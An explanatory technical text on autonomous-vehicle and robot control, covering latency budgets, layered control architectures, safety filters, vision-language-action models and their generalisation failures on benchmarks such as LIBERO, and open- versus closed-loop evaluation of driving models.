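Werner, Heintzenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Drifting in the Future*, made a production Mercedes-AMG drift around circles and figures of eight by itself. Its steering lagged the command by 140 ms on average and its engine torque by 280 ms. In simulation, a delay above 95 ms caused catastrophic oscillations, which a predictor reduced. With a predictor that looked 170 ms ahead, the real car stayed within 1.1 m of its path. That error is much larger than the van's, but a drifting car's rear tyres slide the whole time, which makes it far harder to control than a car making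 a gentle lane movement.

### Where the 0.3 s goes

The example car's response time could divide up as follows, counting from the last measurement that confirms the van:

- Sensing takes 0.06 s to expose, read out and transfer an image, during which the car travels 0.6 m.
- Computing takes 0.10 s, or 1.0 m.
- Actuation takes 0.14 s, or 1.4 m, if the steering is as slow as in the Mercedes.

A faster neural network would shorten only the delay between camera capture and motor signal, and perhaps not by much. *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) reports a median of 59.5 ms for this delay on a model car, of which the network took 2.5 ms. Most of the rest was communication, since the images and commands travelled over Wi-Fi.

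Full-size cars lose time this way too, even between programs on the same computer. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) replaced the method of communication between modules on a car running Autoware, an open-source driving system. According to its partly estimated figures, the change cut the average time from sensing to decision by 232 ms, which is most of the example car's total response time.

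Actuation can be slower than in the Mercedes. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) measured an average of 306 ms between the operator's command and the movement of a remotely driven vehicle. Subtracting the other delays left about 270 ms for actuation, including the steering controller. If the example car's actuators were that slow, its response time would be 0.43 s, and it would oscillate at 10 m/s even with a gain of 0.5.

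Quoting only the network's computing time can therefore be misleading. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested DriveVA, a large driving model, against a deadline of 1.2 s. The model met the deadline on computing time alone, but on the test track its plans took a median of 1.50 s end to end. A car at 10 m/s covers 15 m in that time. Average delays can also be misleading, because the slowest responses mattered most for safety in *COLA* (2023), a study of delays in self-driving software.

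### Fast layers under slow ones

Designers limit the damage from slow computation by dividing control into layers that run at different rates. A typical arrangement for the car might be:

| Layer | Updates per second | Output | Distance driven between updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | 1 | Pass on the left, or wait | 10 m |
| Planning | 10 | Trajectory for the next few seconds | 1 m |
| Tracking | 50 | Steering angle and acceleration | 0.2 m |
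| Motor control | 1,000 | Current in the steering motor | 0.01 m |

One plan may take nearly 100 ms to compute, which is too slow to control the motor directly because the motor's current can change a great deal within a few milliseconds. Each layer therefore gives the one below it a target, and the lower layer corrects errors many times before the next target arrives. If one plan is late, the tracking layer can keep following the previous one, which still covers the next few seconds.

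*Nonholonomic dynamics and control of road vehicles* (2021) describes the lowest layer of such a stack. One controller computes the desired steering angle, and a second adjusts the steering torque until the wheels reach it. The actual angle always lags somewhat behind the desired one. If the designer of the tracking law doesn't account for this lag, the control loop has more delay than they assumed.

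Drones have a similar structure. In an example from *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a drone updates its map about twice a second and its trajectory ten times a second. Its flight controller runs 200 times a second, using motion measurements that can arrive 1,000 times a second.

### What each layer may override

Layers also need rules for when their outputs conflict, and robot designers have changed their minds about these rules. *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) introduced the subsumption architecture, which Brooks used in the robot Allen and his other layered robots. A higher layer can replace the data flowing through a lower one, which continues to run. If the higher layer produces nothing in time, the lower layer's output takes effect again, and the robot still behaves sensibly.

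This provides a fallback when a higher layer is late, but not when it is wrong. If a higher layer commands a path into the van, it can suppress the layer that would have avoided the collision. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) cites a critique by Hartley, who built such a system and found that the low level should sometimes override the higher ones. Hartley also found that small changes to a low-level behaviour meant redesigning the whole controller, because the higher layers interfered with that behaviour's internal workings. Gat adds that there is no record of Herbert, the can-collecting robot, ever completing its whole task flawlessly.

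Several groups then independently developed three-layer architectures, whose layers Gat calls the controller, the sequencer and the deliberator. The controller runs fast feedback loops and keeps almost no memory. The sequencer keeps a record of what has happened and selects which loop runs, with which settings. The deliberator handles slow computations such as planning, and the sequencer may change behaviours several times before a plan is ready. The upper layers choose and adjust the loops but don't alter their internal workings. The controller must detect when it has failed so that the upper layers can respond.

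Today's cars mix the two approaches. The planner sends the tracking layer a target, much as in a three-layer design, but some lower or separate systems can override it. Electronic stability control, for example, can brake single wheels to stop a skid, regardless of the planner's target. According to *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), Autoware duplicates parts of its sensing, localisation, planning and control so that the car can still perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop, when the main software fails.

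| Design | What a higher layer may do | What a lower layer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Subsumption | Replace a lower layer's data | Take effect again if the higher layer is silent |
| Three layers | Select a feedback loop and its settings | Report failure |
| Today's cars | Set a target | Limit or replace unsafe commands |

A lower-level system that is allowed to override higher-level commands is useful only if it is switched on. Volvo's emergency braking was one such system, but Uber had disabled it in the car that crashed in Tempe.

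### When the machine differs from the model

The bicycle model is accurate for the gentle 3 s manoeuvre because the tyres hardly slip. In the emergency swerve on the wet road, the sideways acceleration reaches 4.9 m/s², and the model gives a steering angle of 7.8°. Real tyres slide somewhat at that acceleration, so the car needs a larger angle. Once the tyres reach their grip limit, turning the wheels further no longer makes the car turn more tightly.

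Load and wear also change the car's response. A braking force of 6,000 N slows a 1,500 kg car at 4 m/s². With 400 kg of passengers and luggage, the same force gives 3.2 m/s², and the stopping distance from 10 m/s grows from 12.5 m to 15.8 m. A feedback controller can correct this by measuring the deceleration and braking harder, provided the tyres have enough grip.

In a robot arm, joint friction causes a similar problem. Suppose a joint's controller applies 50 Nm of torque per radian of error, and friction holds the joint until the torque exceeds 2 Nm. The joint can then stay 0.04 radians from its target. At the end of a 0.7 m arm, the hand can miss by 28 mm, enough to knock over a mug.

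Better measurements of the machine are one remedy. Werner and colleagues first used a simple model in which the steering angle approaches its target without overshooting. The real steering overshot during rapid movements, so they fitted a second model to recorded data. They also found that engine torque rose slowly at low levels, faster in the middle range and slowly again near the top, so a single delay value could not represent it.

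The planner can also leave a margin for the error that remains. Beside the van, the car's offset must stay between 0.70 and 0.80 m. Tracking error uses up this range twice, because the car may drift either way:

2 × tracking error + perception error ≤ 0.10 m

If perception can be off by up to 0.04 m, the car must follow its planned path to within 0.03 m. Otherwise it has to cross the lane line or wait, no matter how good the plan is.

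### Safety filters

A safety filter is a small program between the controller and the actuators. It passes safe commands through unchanged and replaces each unsafe command with the closest safe one. The filter doesn't need to find a good way to drive, so it can be much simpler than the planner, and engineers can check it more thoroughly.

Suppose the filter requires the car always to be able to stop before the van, after a response time of 0.3 s and with braking at 4 m/s². At speed v, the distance to the van must then be at least:

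0.3v + v²/8

The car is 16 m away at 10 m/s, and a faulty controller commands an acceleration of 1 m/s². The filter calculates that 0.1 s later the car would have 15.0 m left but need 15.8 m, so the command is unsafe. The filter instead sends the mildest command that satisfies the rule, which is braking at 1.8 m/s². For the next 0.1 s, the rule would require braking at about 3.6 m/s². The required braking never exceeds 4 m/s², so a car that starts within the rule can always keep to it.

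The guarantee depends on the numbers in the rule, so the heavily loaded car, which managed only 3.2 m/s² with the same braking force, could still hit the van. The filter also gets the distance to the van from perception, so it cannot respond to a van that no sensor has detected.

A badly designed filter can also block a good manoeuvre. A car correctly steering around the van at 10 m/s comes within 15.5 m of it, and a filter that considers only braking would stop the car. The designer has to make the filter check steering too, which is harder because two commands now affect safety, and the safe combination closest to the requested commands may be a mild swerve with some braking.

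Werner and colleagues use similar mathematics for a different purpose. When their controller calls for a movement that the car cannot make, the software selects a nearby one that the car can make. It prioritizes controlling the skid over following the path accurately, because a spinning car can't follow any path.

### Controllers learned in simulation

Some machines are too complicated to control with a short formula like the Stanley controller. A four-legged robot typically has twelve motors, and the forces on it change abruptly whenever a foot touches the ground. Engineers often train a neural network to control the motors, using reinforcement learning in simulation, where falls don't damage a real robot. Running 4,000 simulated robots in parallel at real-time speed produces five and a half months of experience in an hour.

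A network trained on one exact simulation may rely on details that don't hold for the real robot, such as a motor that responds instantly. Designers therefore use domain randomisation, which gives each simulated robot its own floor friction, payload, motor strength and delay. The network has to learn movements that work for all of them, and these should then also work on the real robot. The network usually outputs target joint angles, and a simple, fast feedback loop at each joint converts them into torque.

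The designer has to choose how widely to vary these values. Too narrow a range may leave out the real robot, but too wide a range tends to produce slow, cautious movement, because every step must also work on ice. One solution is to give the network a short history of its measurements and commands. If a foot has just slid further than the command should have moved it, the floor is probably slippery. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, treats this as an implicit form of state estimation. Training still covers only the variations the programmers included, so a robot trained on hard floors with a full range of friction has no experience of mud.

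There is less evidence that learned controllers work for cars at the limit of grip. Werner and colleagues note that most published results for learned drift controllers are still confined to simulation, with little evidence of reliable use on real vehicles. They attribute this to the difficulty of transferring controllers from simulation to real cars, sensitivity to model errors and the amount of training data needed. Their own controller on the Mercedes uses explicit equations, with parameters fitted to measurements of the car.

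### Finding the fault in a log

If the car scrapes the van, an engineer can use the car's recorded data to find out whether planning or control failed. The engineer compares the planned path, the commanded steering angle, and the car's measured steering angle and position.

| Planned path | Commanded angle | Measured result | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too close to the van | Fits the plan | Car follows the plan | Planning, or perception if the van's recorded position is wrong |
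| Keeps the gap | Too small or too late | Wheels follow the command | Tracking law, or late data |
| Keeps the gap | Correct | Wheels fall short of the command | Steering actuator |
| Keeps the gap | Correct | Wheels follow, but the car runs wide | Tyre grip, or the model of the car |

The engineer first has to allow for the normal delay. At the start of the manoeuvre, the commanded angle changes by 2.5° per second. With a lag of 0.14 s, the measured angle is 0.35° behind, half the peak angle, even though the steering is working properly. Shifting the measured curve by the known lag removes this difference. The engineer then has to explain any difference that remains.

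A large tracking error can come from the planner rather than the controller. If the plan required the 6.3 m/s² swerve on a road where grip limits acceleration to 4.9 m/s², no controller could have followed it. An engineer should therefore check the planned acceleration against the available grip before looking for a fault in the tracking law.

When engineers can't tell from a log whether the plan or the controller caused an error, repeating the test with another controller can help. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* ran DriveVA with two controllers that received identical plans. If one controller follows a plan well and the other doesn't, the plan is at least drivable.

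The measured position can also be wrong, because it comes from the car's own state estimate. If that estimate is off by 0.3 m, the log may show perfect tracking while the car scrapes the van. To detect this error, the engineer needs a measurement the controller did not use, such as the distance to the lane line in a recorded camera image.

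## Learning the whole link from data

In the designs described so far, people chose what each part of the system passes to the next, such as boxes around objects, predicates, plans and steering angles. A neural network can instead learn from recorded examples to turn camera images and an instruction directly into motor commands. In robotics, this is usually a vision-language-action model (VLA). Nobody writes down what "mug" means for the arm, so to find out whether the model has grounded the word, researchers have to change the scene or the instruction and check whether the movement changes correctly.

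### From images and words to movement

Engineers usually build a VLA from a vision-language model trained on images and text from the internet. The model divides each camera image into patches and converts each patch and each piece of the instruction into a list of numbers called a token. A mechanism called attention then updates each token with a weighted mix of information from the others, so patches showing a mug can take in information from the word "mug". The last part of the network converts the result into actions.

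*Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), a model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, represents an action for one arm as ten numbers. Three give the hand's position, six give its orientation, and one gives how far the gripper is closed. Three angles would be enough for the orientation, but angles jump from 359° to 0°, which the six numbers avoid. A robot with two arms needs 20 numbers for each moment.

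The model outputs actions in short sequences called chunks. A chunk of 50 actions at 50 Hz covers one second and, for two arms, contains 1,000 numbers. A network can produce a chunk in two main ways.

The first method is to write actions as text. The network divides the range of each number into steps and outputs one token after another. If 256 steps cover a workspace 1 m wide, each step is about 4 mm. Writing 1,000 tokens in sequence is slow, so a method called FAST first describes each movement as a sum of slow and fast waves. A smooth movement needs only a few waves, and frequent combinations can share a token. This compression slightly distorts the movement, so Meituan's engineers used FAST only for the first stage of training, then switched to the second method, flow matching.

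Flow matching turns random noise into a movement in steps. In training, the software mixes a demonstrated action a with random noise n:

x = (1 − t)n + ta

Here t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the action). The network receives the mixture, t, the images and the instruction, and learns to predict the velocity v = a − n, which leads from the noise to the action. To produce a new action, the software starts with noise and repeatedly adds a small part of the predicted velocity, for example a tenth of it at each of ten steps. All the numbers in the chunk change together, so the network does not have to generate them one by one.

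Flow matching also handles tasks with more than one good solution. Suppose a hand has to get past a plate, and half the demonstrations pass 10 cm to its left (+10) and half 10 cm to its right (−10). A network trained to output the single number with the smallest squared error would output 0, the middle of the plate. Flow matching starts from random noise, which in this example has a typical size of 10 cm. If the starting value is +3.0 cm, an ideal network first moves it towards the average, to +2.1 cm after four steps, because either side is still possible. As the share of noise shrinks, a positive value becomes strong evidence for the left side, and the last steps move it to +10 cm. A start at −3.0 cm would end at −10 cm.

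### One second without new information

If the robot carries out all 50 actions before it uses a new image, it cannot react to anything that happens in the meantime, such as the mug tipping over or a child reaching in front of the arm. The fast feedback loops at the joints keep running, but they steer towards targets the model computed from the old image. A hand moving at 0.5 m/s covers half a metre in that second, and the car approaching the van would cover 10 m.

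Computing time adds to this delay. If the model needs 0.1 s per chunk, the robot can take 1.1 s to respond to an event that occurs just after an image is taken, even if the software computes the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one. Using only the first half of each chunk reduces this to 0.6 s. But a new chunk may start from different noise and send the arm past the other side of the plate, which makes the arm jerk. *Meituan-Robotics-0* merges each new chunk with the commands already being carried out to keep the movement smooth.

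Late actions considerably reduce a robot's success rate. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven vision-language-action models (VLAs) in simulation while disrupting their commands. The models kept on average 48% of their normal success rate when commands were delayed, and 70% when the software dropped some of them.

### Why designers split the model again

In March 2023, Google presented PaLM-E, a model that produced commands in English, such as "move the blue block to the left". A second, smaller model on the robot translated them into motion. RT-2, announced that July, worked without a second model. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, it produced a string of eight numbers for each camera image, which set the gripper's position, rotation and opening. Workers had remotely operated 13 robots for 17 months to record more than 130,000 examples.

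RT-2 could follow the command "move coke can to Taylor Swift" by moving the can to a photograph of the singer, who appeared nowhere in the robot data. It had learned her name and face from internet data and the movement from robot data. Even its smallest version produced only about five actions a second, compared with the 50 or so that a robot should ideally receive, so the robot moved jerkily. Five members of the RT-2 team left to help found the company Physical Intelligence. Its models π0 and π0.5, which appear in most of the tests below, use flow matching to generate up to 50 actions at a time.

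In July 2026 Google DeepMind introduced two models. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes* describes the first, Gemini Robotics 2, as a VLA for machines from tabletop arms to humanoids. The second, Gemini Robotics ER 2, reasons about the scene and acts as a higher-level control system. The pairing restores the split that RT-2 removed, though both parts are now far more capable.

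Speed and memory are two reasons to separate planning from motion control. If a reasoning model takes 2 s to work out what to do next, a robot running at 50 Hz needs 100 actions in that time. The motion model in *Meituan-Robotics-0* uses only the current images, so once a cupboard door closes, it has no record of what was inside. Meituan added a program that summarises short stretches of video as events, another that stores the events, and a planner that runs only when an event changes what the robot should do. In demonstrations, the robot set aside a task whose conditions weren't met and resumed it later, but Meituan reports no success rates for this part of the system.

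The arrangement resembles the older three-layer architectures, except that the upper layer may pass down a sentence instead of feedback-loop settings. A planner that correctly outputs "pick up the mug" is useful only if the motion model then moves the robot to the mug.

### Results on unfamiliar tasks

A model's success rate can depend heavily on the choice of test. Meituan reports that its model succeeded 93.6% of the time on the RoboTwin 2.0 benchmark but 15.73% of the time on another, RoboDojo, even with recent history added to its input. On a real robot, it plugged in an Ethernet cable 70% of the time after further training on human corrections.

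Those corrections address a general weakness of learning from demonstrations. A skilled operator rarely misses the socket, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from a miss. In Meituan's procedure, the robot runs by itself until it goes wrong. It then returns to an earlier point, and a person shows the right movement from there. The software keeps the person's movement as an example to follow and the robot's as an example to avoid.

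Toyota Research Institute ran a more careful comparison in 2025, with blind, randomised trials on real robots and in simulation. Pretraining on many tasks made its models more robust and let them learn new tasks from less data. The institute was testing its own models, but blinding at least prevented the operators' expectations from affecting the scores. The study measured how much broad training helps rather than how well a robot performs in a kitchen it has never been in.

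University researchers have tested the second question more directly, on a small scale. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, trained a VLA on 400 demonstrations with a real UR5e arm. The model succeeded in all 40 trials with familiar positions and in 3 of 40 with new ones. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a pilot with six tasks that all used the same arrangement of four objects, so only the instructions distinguished them. VLA-Adapter made the same movement whatever the instruction, and never succeeded. A modified version had a success rate of 50%, or 40% with reworded instructions.

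Both groups were proposing remedies, so they had an interest in a weak baseline. Their results are still useful because, unlike the developers' figures, they separate a robot's skill at moving from its ability to choose the right movement.

### What happens when the mug moves

Most research groups test VLAs on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a salad dressing bottle in a basket. The best models succeed more than 95% of the time. But the test scenes are nearly identical to the training scenes, with objects shifted by amounts too small to notice, so a model could score well by repeating a memorised movement.

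In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) made larger changes to the scenes and instructions. Success rates above 90% fell to zero for several models when objects changed places. When they removed the bottle, a model still closed the gripper where the bottle usually stood. It also still fetched the bottle when they replaced the instruction with "xxx".

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models while varying seven conditions separately. The table gives success rates in percent for five of the models and four of the conditions.

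| Model | Original scene | Camera moved | Arm starts in another pose | Instruction reworded | Objects added or moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 77.1 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 34.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 70.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 70.3 |

For several models, moving the camera lowered scores more than any other change, even though the mug and the arm were in their usual places. A camera on the robot's wrist helps because it moves with the hand. After a camera change, OpenVLA-OFT scored 59.7% with the wrist camera and 16.8% without it. In the last column, several models performed well with extra objects present but failed when the target moved.

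The fairly good scores for reworded instructions are weak evidence that a model follows instructions, because a model that ignores them is also unaffected by their wording. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction, its success hardly changed on one group of tasks. Each scene in that group belonged to only one task, so the picture was enough to identify it. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero.

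### Two kinds of shortcut

Some models do respond to the instruction. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded where six VLAs first closed the gripper. When the researchers asked for a different object in a familiar scene, OpenVLA-OFT and two other models still went to the location for the scene's original task. The three π models responded to the new instruction, but usually went to where the requested object had been during training.

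π0.5 was the most interesting case. When an object moved, the attention from its name moved with it to the new position. The network therefore had information about where the object was, but the gripper reached it in only 42 of 200 attempts. The researchers then blocked connections inside the network to find out why. Information from the instruction can reach the actions through the image tokens, which link the name to a place in the current picture. It can also reach them directly, without involving the picture.

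By a stricter count, the unmodified model reached the moved object 29 times in 200. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to zero, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64. The direct route was apparently steering the arm towards the object's old position. In the original scenes, the arm still reached the object 199 times in 200 with the direct route blocked, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the conflict.

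The remedy uses the velocity in flow matching. At each step, the software computes how much the velocity changes because of the image route (g) and because of the direct route (d), then uses

v + a × g − d

instead of v, where a is a strength that the designer chooses. On one group of LIBERO-PRO tasks with moved objects, success rose from 16.6% to 40.8% without further training. This is a large improvement, but the arm still failed more often than not.

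Chen, Hou and colleagues examined 381 attempts by π0.5 under changed conditions. In 69% of them, the arm carried out all or part of a familiar task instead of the requested one. The movement itself broke down in only 4%. In nine tests, the researchers swapped two objects and also shifted them slightly. The arm adjusted to the shift every time, so its hand-eye coordination was fine, but it went to the wrong object.

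If every demonstration of "pick up the mug" has the mug in nearly the same place, a network that finds the mug and one that memorises the place fit the data equally well. More demonstrations of the same kind don't help. Demonstrations in which the same instruction requires a different movement do, because the memorised movement is then wrong.

Chen, Hou and colleagues first tried to create such examples by mirroring the simulated scenes front to back. This cut the success rate on ordinary scenes from 94% to 24%, because the mirrored pictures looked too much like the originals for the network to match each one to the right movement. Mirroring left to right worked better. On the real arm, they spread the 400 demonstrations over four layouts and trained on matching pairs, and success at new positions rose from 3 to 35 out of 40. The number of demonstrations stayed the same, so the improvement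 came from the variety of layouts.

A model can also learn to associate a word directly with a movement. In *Preparing Morning Coffee*, a test in *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the word "red" triggered a learned downward movement even when the scene required a different one. Instructions about how to do a task are harder still than instructions about what to do. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) distinguishes the two and reports that current models do not reliably follow instructions about how to act, such as where to grip an object or which path to take. A passenger who says "go around it, but leave plenty of room" gives both kinds of instruction.

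### Whether newer models have closed the gap

On LIBERO-Plus, newer models have closed much of the gap between success rates in the original and altered scenes. OpenVLA-OFT averages about 73% if all seven types of change count equally. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) cites an average of 85.7% for π0.5, though the two averages may weight the changes differently. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for its own model, about ten points below its 98.2% in the original scenes, and notes that large rearrangements of objects remain a problem.

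The gap is much wider when the correct movement changes. On LIBERO-PRO, the figures from Chen, Hou and colleagues average 27% for π0.5 when objects swap places and 26% when the task changes. For GR00T-N1.7, a newer NVIDIA model, they average 1% and 20%.

Some earlier scores were too low because the test software didn't give the model the instruction for the changed task. In the public LIBERO-PRO ranking, π0.5 averages only 1% on changed tasks, but Singh and Kanjilal (2026) point out in *RageVLA* that this result depends on which instruction the software passes to the model. They cite a re-evaluation that used the instruction from the changed task, in which π0.5 scored 26%.

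Singh and Kanjilal's own model averages 55% on moved objects and changed tasks, the best result for a VLA in their comparison. It has only 0.21 billion parameters, while π0.5 builds on a vision-language model with about 3 billion. A separate perception stage gives the action network a list of objects with their positions, accurate to about 3 mm. The training software placed every object at random, so memorising locations did not help. To check that the model used the list, Singh and Kanjilal shuffled the positions in it but left the camera images unchanged, and success fell from 96.5% to 21.5%.

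The result suggests that size was not the main problem. But it comes from a company's own test of a single training run, in simulation, and the perception stage had learned the objects from perfect labels. Neither those labels nor the millimetre accuracy would be available in a real kitchen.

In *LIBERO-MOR*, another recent test, seven models succeeded 79% to 97% of the time under normal conditions but 40% to 63% under disturbances. Blocking part of the camera's view reduced success the most. π0.5 scored highest in both conditions, but strong motion blur cut its success rate to less than 1% of its normal level.

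Averages also hide the pattern of these failures. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested OpenVLA-OFT on one group of tasks under 22 fixed changes. The model scored above 80% under eleven of them and zero under seven. For someone deciding where to use the robot, knowing which seven changes caused complete failure matters more than knowing the average.

### End-to-end driving

An end-to-end driving model maps camera images, and sometimes other sensor data, to a trajectory or to steering and pedal commands. The learned planners described earlier start from a finished state estimate instead. Engineers usually train end-to-end models to reproduce what human drivers did. If training adjusts every part of the network to reduce the driving error, the parts that process images learn to pick out whatever features help with driving, whether or not engineers have a name for them.

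Rare situations contribute little to such training. Suppose drivers move 0.70 m sideways to pass a parked van in 1% of the recorded frames and stay in the lane centre in the rest. A network that always stays in the centre would hit every van, yet its average sideways error would be only 0.7 cm. Engineers therefore have to give difficult scenes more weight, or train the network in simulation, where hitting the van affects what it learns.

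Small errors also lead to unfamiliar images, as they do for robots. A human driver is rarely 0.5 m off course, so the recordings contain few examples of steering back. A car that drifts that far has to rely on what the network learned from those few examples.

### Does the stated reason match the path?

Some driving models output a trajectory together with text, such as "a van is blocking the lane, so I will pass on the left". This text would be useful to engineers and accident investigators if it described how the model produced the trajectory. But a network can learn to predict a plausible sentence and a plausible trajectory from the same image without either depending on the other.

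A program can check whether the model's sentence agrees with its trajectory by turning the sentence into a condition the trajectory must meet. "Pass on the left" requires an offset of at least +0.70 m beside the van, so a trajectory that stops behind the van contradicts it. A model can score high on agreement and still choose badly. If drivers pass on the left in 95% of the recorded cases, a model that always writes "left" and steers left will score perfectly, even when an oncoming lorry makes waiting the right choice.

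A better test changes the words and keeps the image the same. SimLingo, a camera-only driving model from 2025, uses this idea in training by pairing one scene with several instructions. The network has to produce a different trajectory for each, so it can't rely on the image alone. The robot training above instead kept the instruction the same and changed the scene.

NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, also from 2025, generates a short causal explanation along with its trajectory. Its engineers used reinforcement learning to reward agreement between the two. That should reduce obvious contradictions, but the network can also get a high reward by fitting the explanation to a trajectory it would have produced anyway. To test whether the explanation affects the trajectory, researchers would have to edit the explanation before the model computes the trajectory and measure whether the car's path changes.

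Chen, Hou and colleagues did a similar experiment on robot models, replacing the internal representation of one task with that of another while the arm was moving. With π0.5, the arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 attempts, compared with none without the replacement. The replacement clearly influenced the movement, but the arm never completed the other task.

The sentence and the trajectory can also match when both are wrong. If the network misses the van, it may write "the road is clear" and drive straight ahead.

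### Modules or one network

Sifakis argues that the field is moving from single end-to-end networks to modular designs, with separate functions for perception, reasoning, decisions and memory. His main objection to learned systems is that their behaviour emerges from millions of parameters instead of explicit rules. As with reinforcement learning for planners, training improves average performance but cannot guarantee that the system meets an invariant goal.

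This is a strong argument against relying on the network alone, but modules don't remove the difficulty. Safety filters depend on perception, which is nearly always a learned component. A modular design offers a conditional guarantee. If the measured distance is right to within 0.1 m and the brakes work as assumed, the car will not hit the van. Engineers can test each condition separately, whereas a single network may not produce a measured distance to test.

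Defenders of end-to-end learning object that hand-designed interfaces discard information. A box labelled "van, stationary" leaves out the driver's hand on the door, the exhaust and the wheels turned towards the road, which all suggest that the van is about to move. A designer can add each of these cues only after thinking of it. The Tempe crash supports this objection, because the software had measured the pedestrian's earlier positions but stopped using them because of a rule people had written about object classes.

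The robot results favour neither extreme. Singh and Kanjilal's explicit list of objects helped a small network generalise better than much larger ones, but they also gave the network information the list leaves out, through a compressed image and a code for what is near the gripper. Meituan's engineers kept one network for motion and tested whether extra training on intermediate concepts would help. Training a test model to mark where a robot should touch an object raised its completion rate on five-task sequences from 62.8% to 70.1%. An intermediate concept can therefore be useful in training even if no module passes it on afterwards.

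Sifakis's claim that the industry adopted end-to-end designs very early is doubtful for cars, since Uber's car in Tempe and Baidu's Apollo planner of 2018 were both modular. Many companies have since moved toward end-to-end designs. Tesla says that its driving software now uses a single network to turn camera images into driving commands, and Wayve, a British company that supplies carmakers, also describes its system as end-to-end.

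The system Waymo described in December 2025 combines elements of both approaches. Its engineers can train the main model end to end, and the parts exchange learned representations that have no human names. The model also produces explicit descriptions of objects and roads, and a separate layer checks the trajectories it proposes. This design keeps much of the information that a pure list of objects would lose, while still giving the checking layer explicit descriptions to work with. These accounts come from the companies themselves, and no outsider has published an inspection of the software to confirm them.

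Regulators' questions may lead companies to design systems with explicit outputs, regardless of what engineers prefer. For example, NHTSA asked Tesla for its detection distances in fog. A network that goes straight from pixels to steering doesn't need to compute a detection, so its maker would have to add one or find another way to show how far ahead the car responds to a van.

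## Testing whether the link holds

Suppose one team builds the car's perception software and another builds its steering control, and each has to keep its error beside the van below 0.1 m. The perception error is at most 0.08 m and the steering control's tracking error is at most 0.05 m, so both teams pass their tests. But tracking error counts twice, so the two errors together take up 0.18 m. The corridor is only 0.10 m wide, so the car cannot pass the van within its lane.

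Separate tests also leave out how the parts affect one another. Engineers usually test a planner on perfect object positions, and a detector on recordings from a car that somebody else drove. Neither test includes the planner's response to an intermittent detection, or the camera's view after a poor plan puts the car in an odd position. In Tempe, the system failed after its radar had made a timely detection.

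### Accurate predictions and bad driving

An open-loop test runs the software on a recording and compares its outputs with what the human driver did. The outputs have no effect on the next image. In a closed-loop test, a real or simulated car carries out the commands, so an early error changes what the sensors measure afterwards. Researchers often use open-loop tests because they are cheap and safe.

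A steering network that is off by 0.1° to the left in one frame and 0.1° to the right in the next has the same average absolute error as one that is off by 0.1° to the left in every frame. The first network's car hardly leaves its path, but the second's drifts steadily to the left.

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 networks to steer in CARLA, a driving simulator, and compared each network's error on recordings with the share of trips it completed. Among the better half of the networks, the correlation between mean squared steering error and success in an unfamiliar town had a magnitude of only 0.39, so a linear fit accounts for about 15% of the variation in success. Two networks had the same error in that town, 0.0066, but one completed 4% of its trips and the other 56%.

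Another pair of driving models suggests why. Both often deviated from the correct steering angle by similar amounts, but one made a large, brief mistake in a turn. That model crashed in every trial, while the other completed most of them. A mistake that lasts a second barely changes an error averaged over thousands of frames.

When Codevilla and colleagues added images from cameras facing 30° left and right to the recordings, the correlation rose to 0.77. These images resemble what a car sees after it has started to go off course, so the test covers recovery as well as normal driving.

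*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) repeated the comparison with 82 models on longer and harder simulated routes. It scored driving by multiplying the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions. The best measure from 2018, which counts only whether the network steers left, right or straight, had a correlation of 0.65 with success in the original study but only 0.22 with the new driving score. Because the routes and the score both changed, the drop can't be attributed to either one alone.

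Their remedy is to give an error more weight when the network is uncertain. To estimate uncertainty, the software runs the network several times on the same image, with random parts of the network switched off, and measures how much the answers vary. Weighting errors this way raised the correlation to 0.69, compared with about 0.61 for the best existing measure. The result is encouraging but needs some caution, because many of the 82 models were the same networks at different stages of training or with parts disabled. In outdoor tests with a radio-controlled car, a plain average error predicted the driving score slightly better than the weighted error did. The method also gives little weight to confident mistakes, such as missing a van, which are the most worrying kind.

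### A high score without looking at the traffic

For planners, the two kinds of test can give opposite results. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared several planners on nuPlan, including PDM-Open, a small network that receives only the centre line of the route and the car's own recent motion. It has no information about other vehicles, so it could avoid a parked van only by luck.

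| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model (rules) | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules, with a learned correction) | 84 | 92 |

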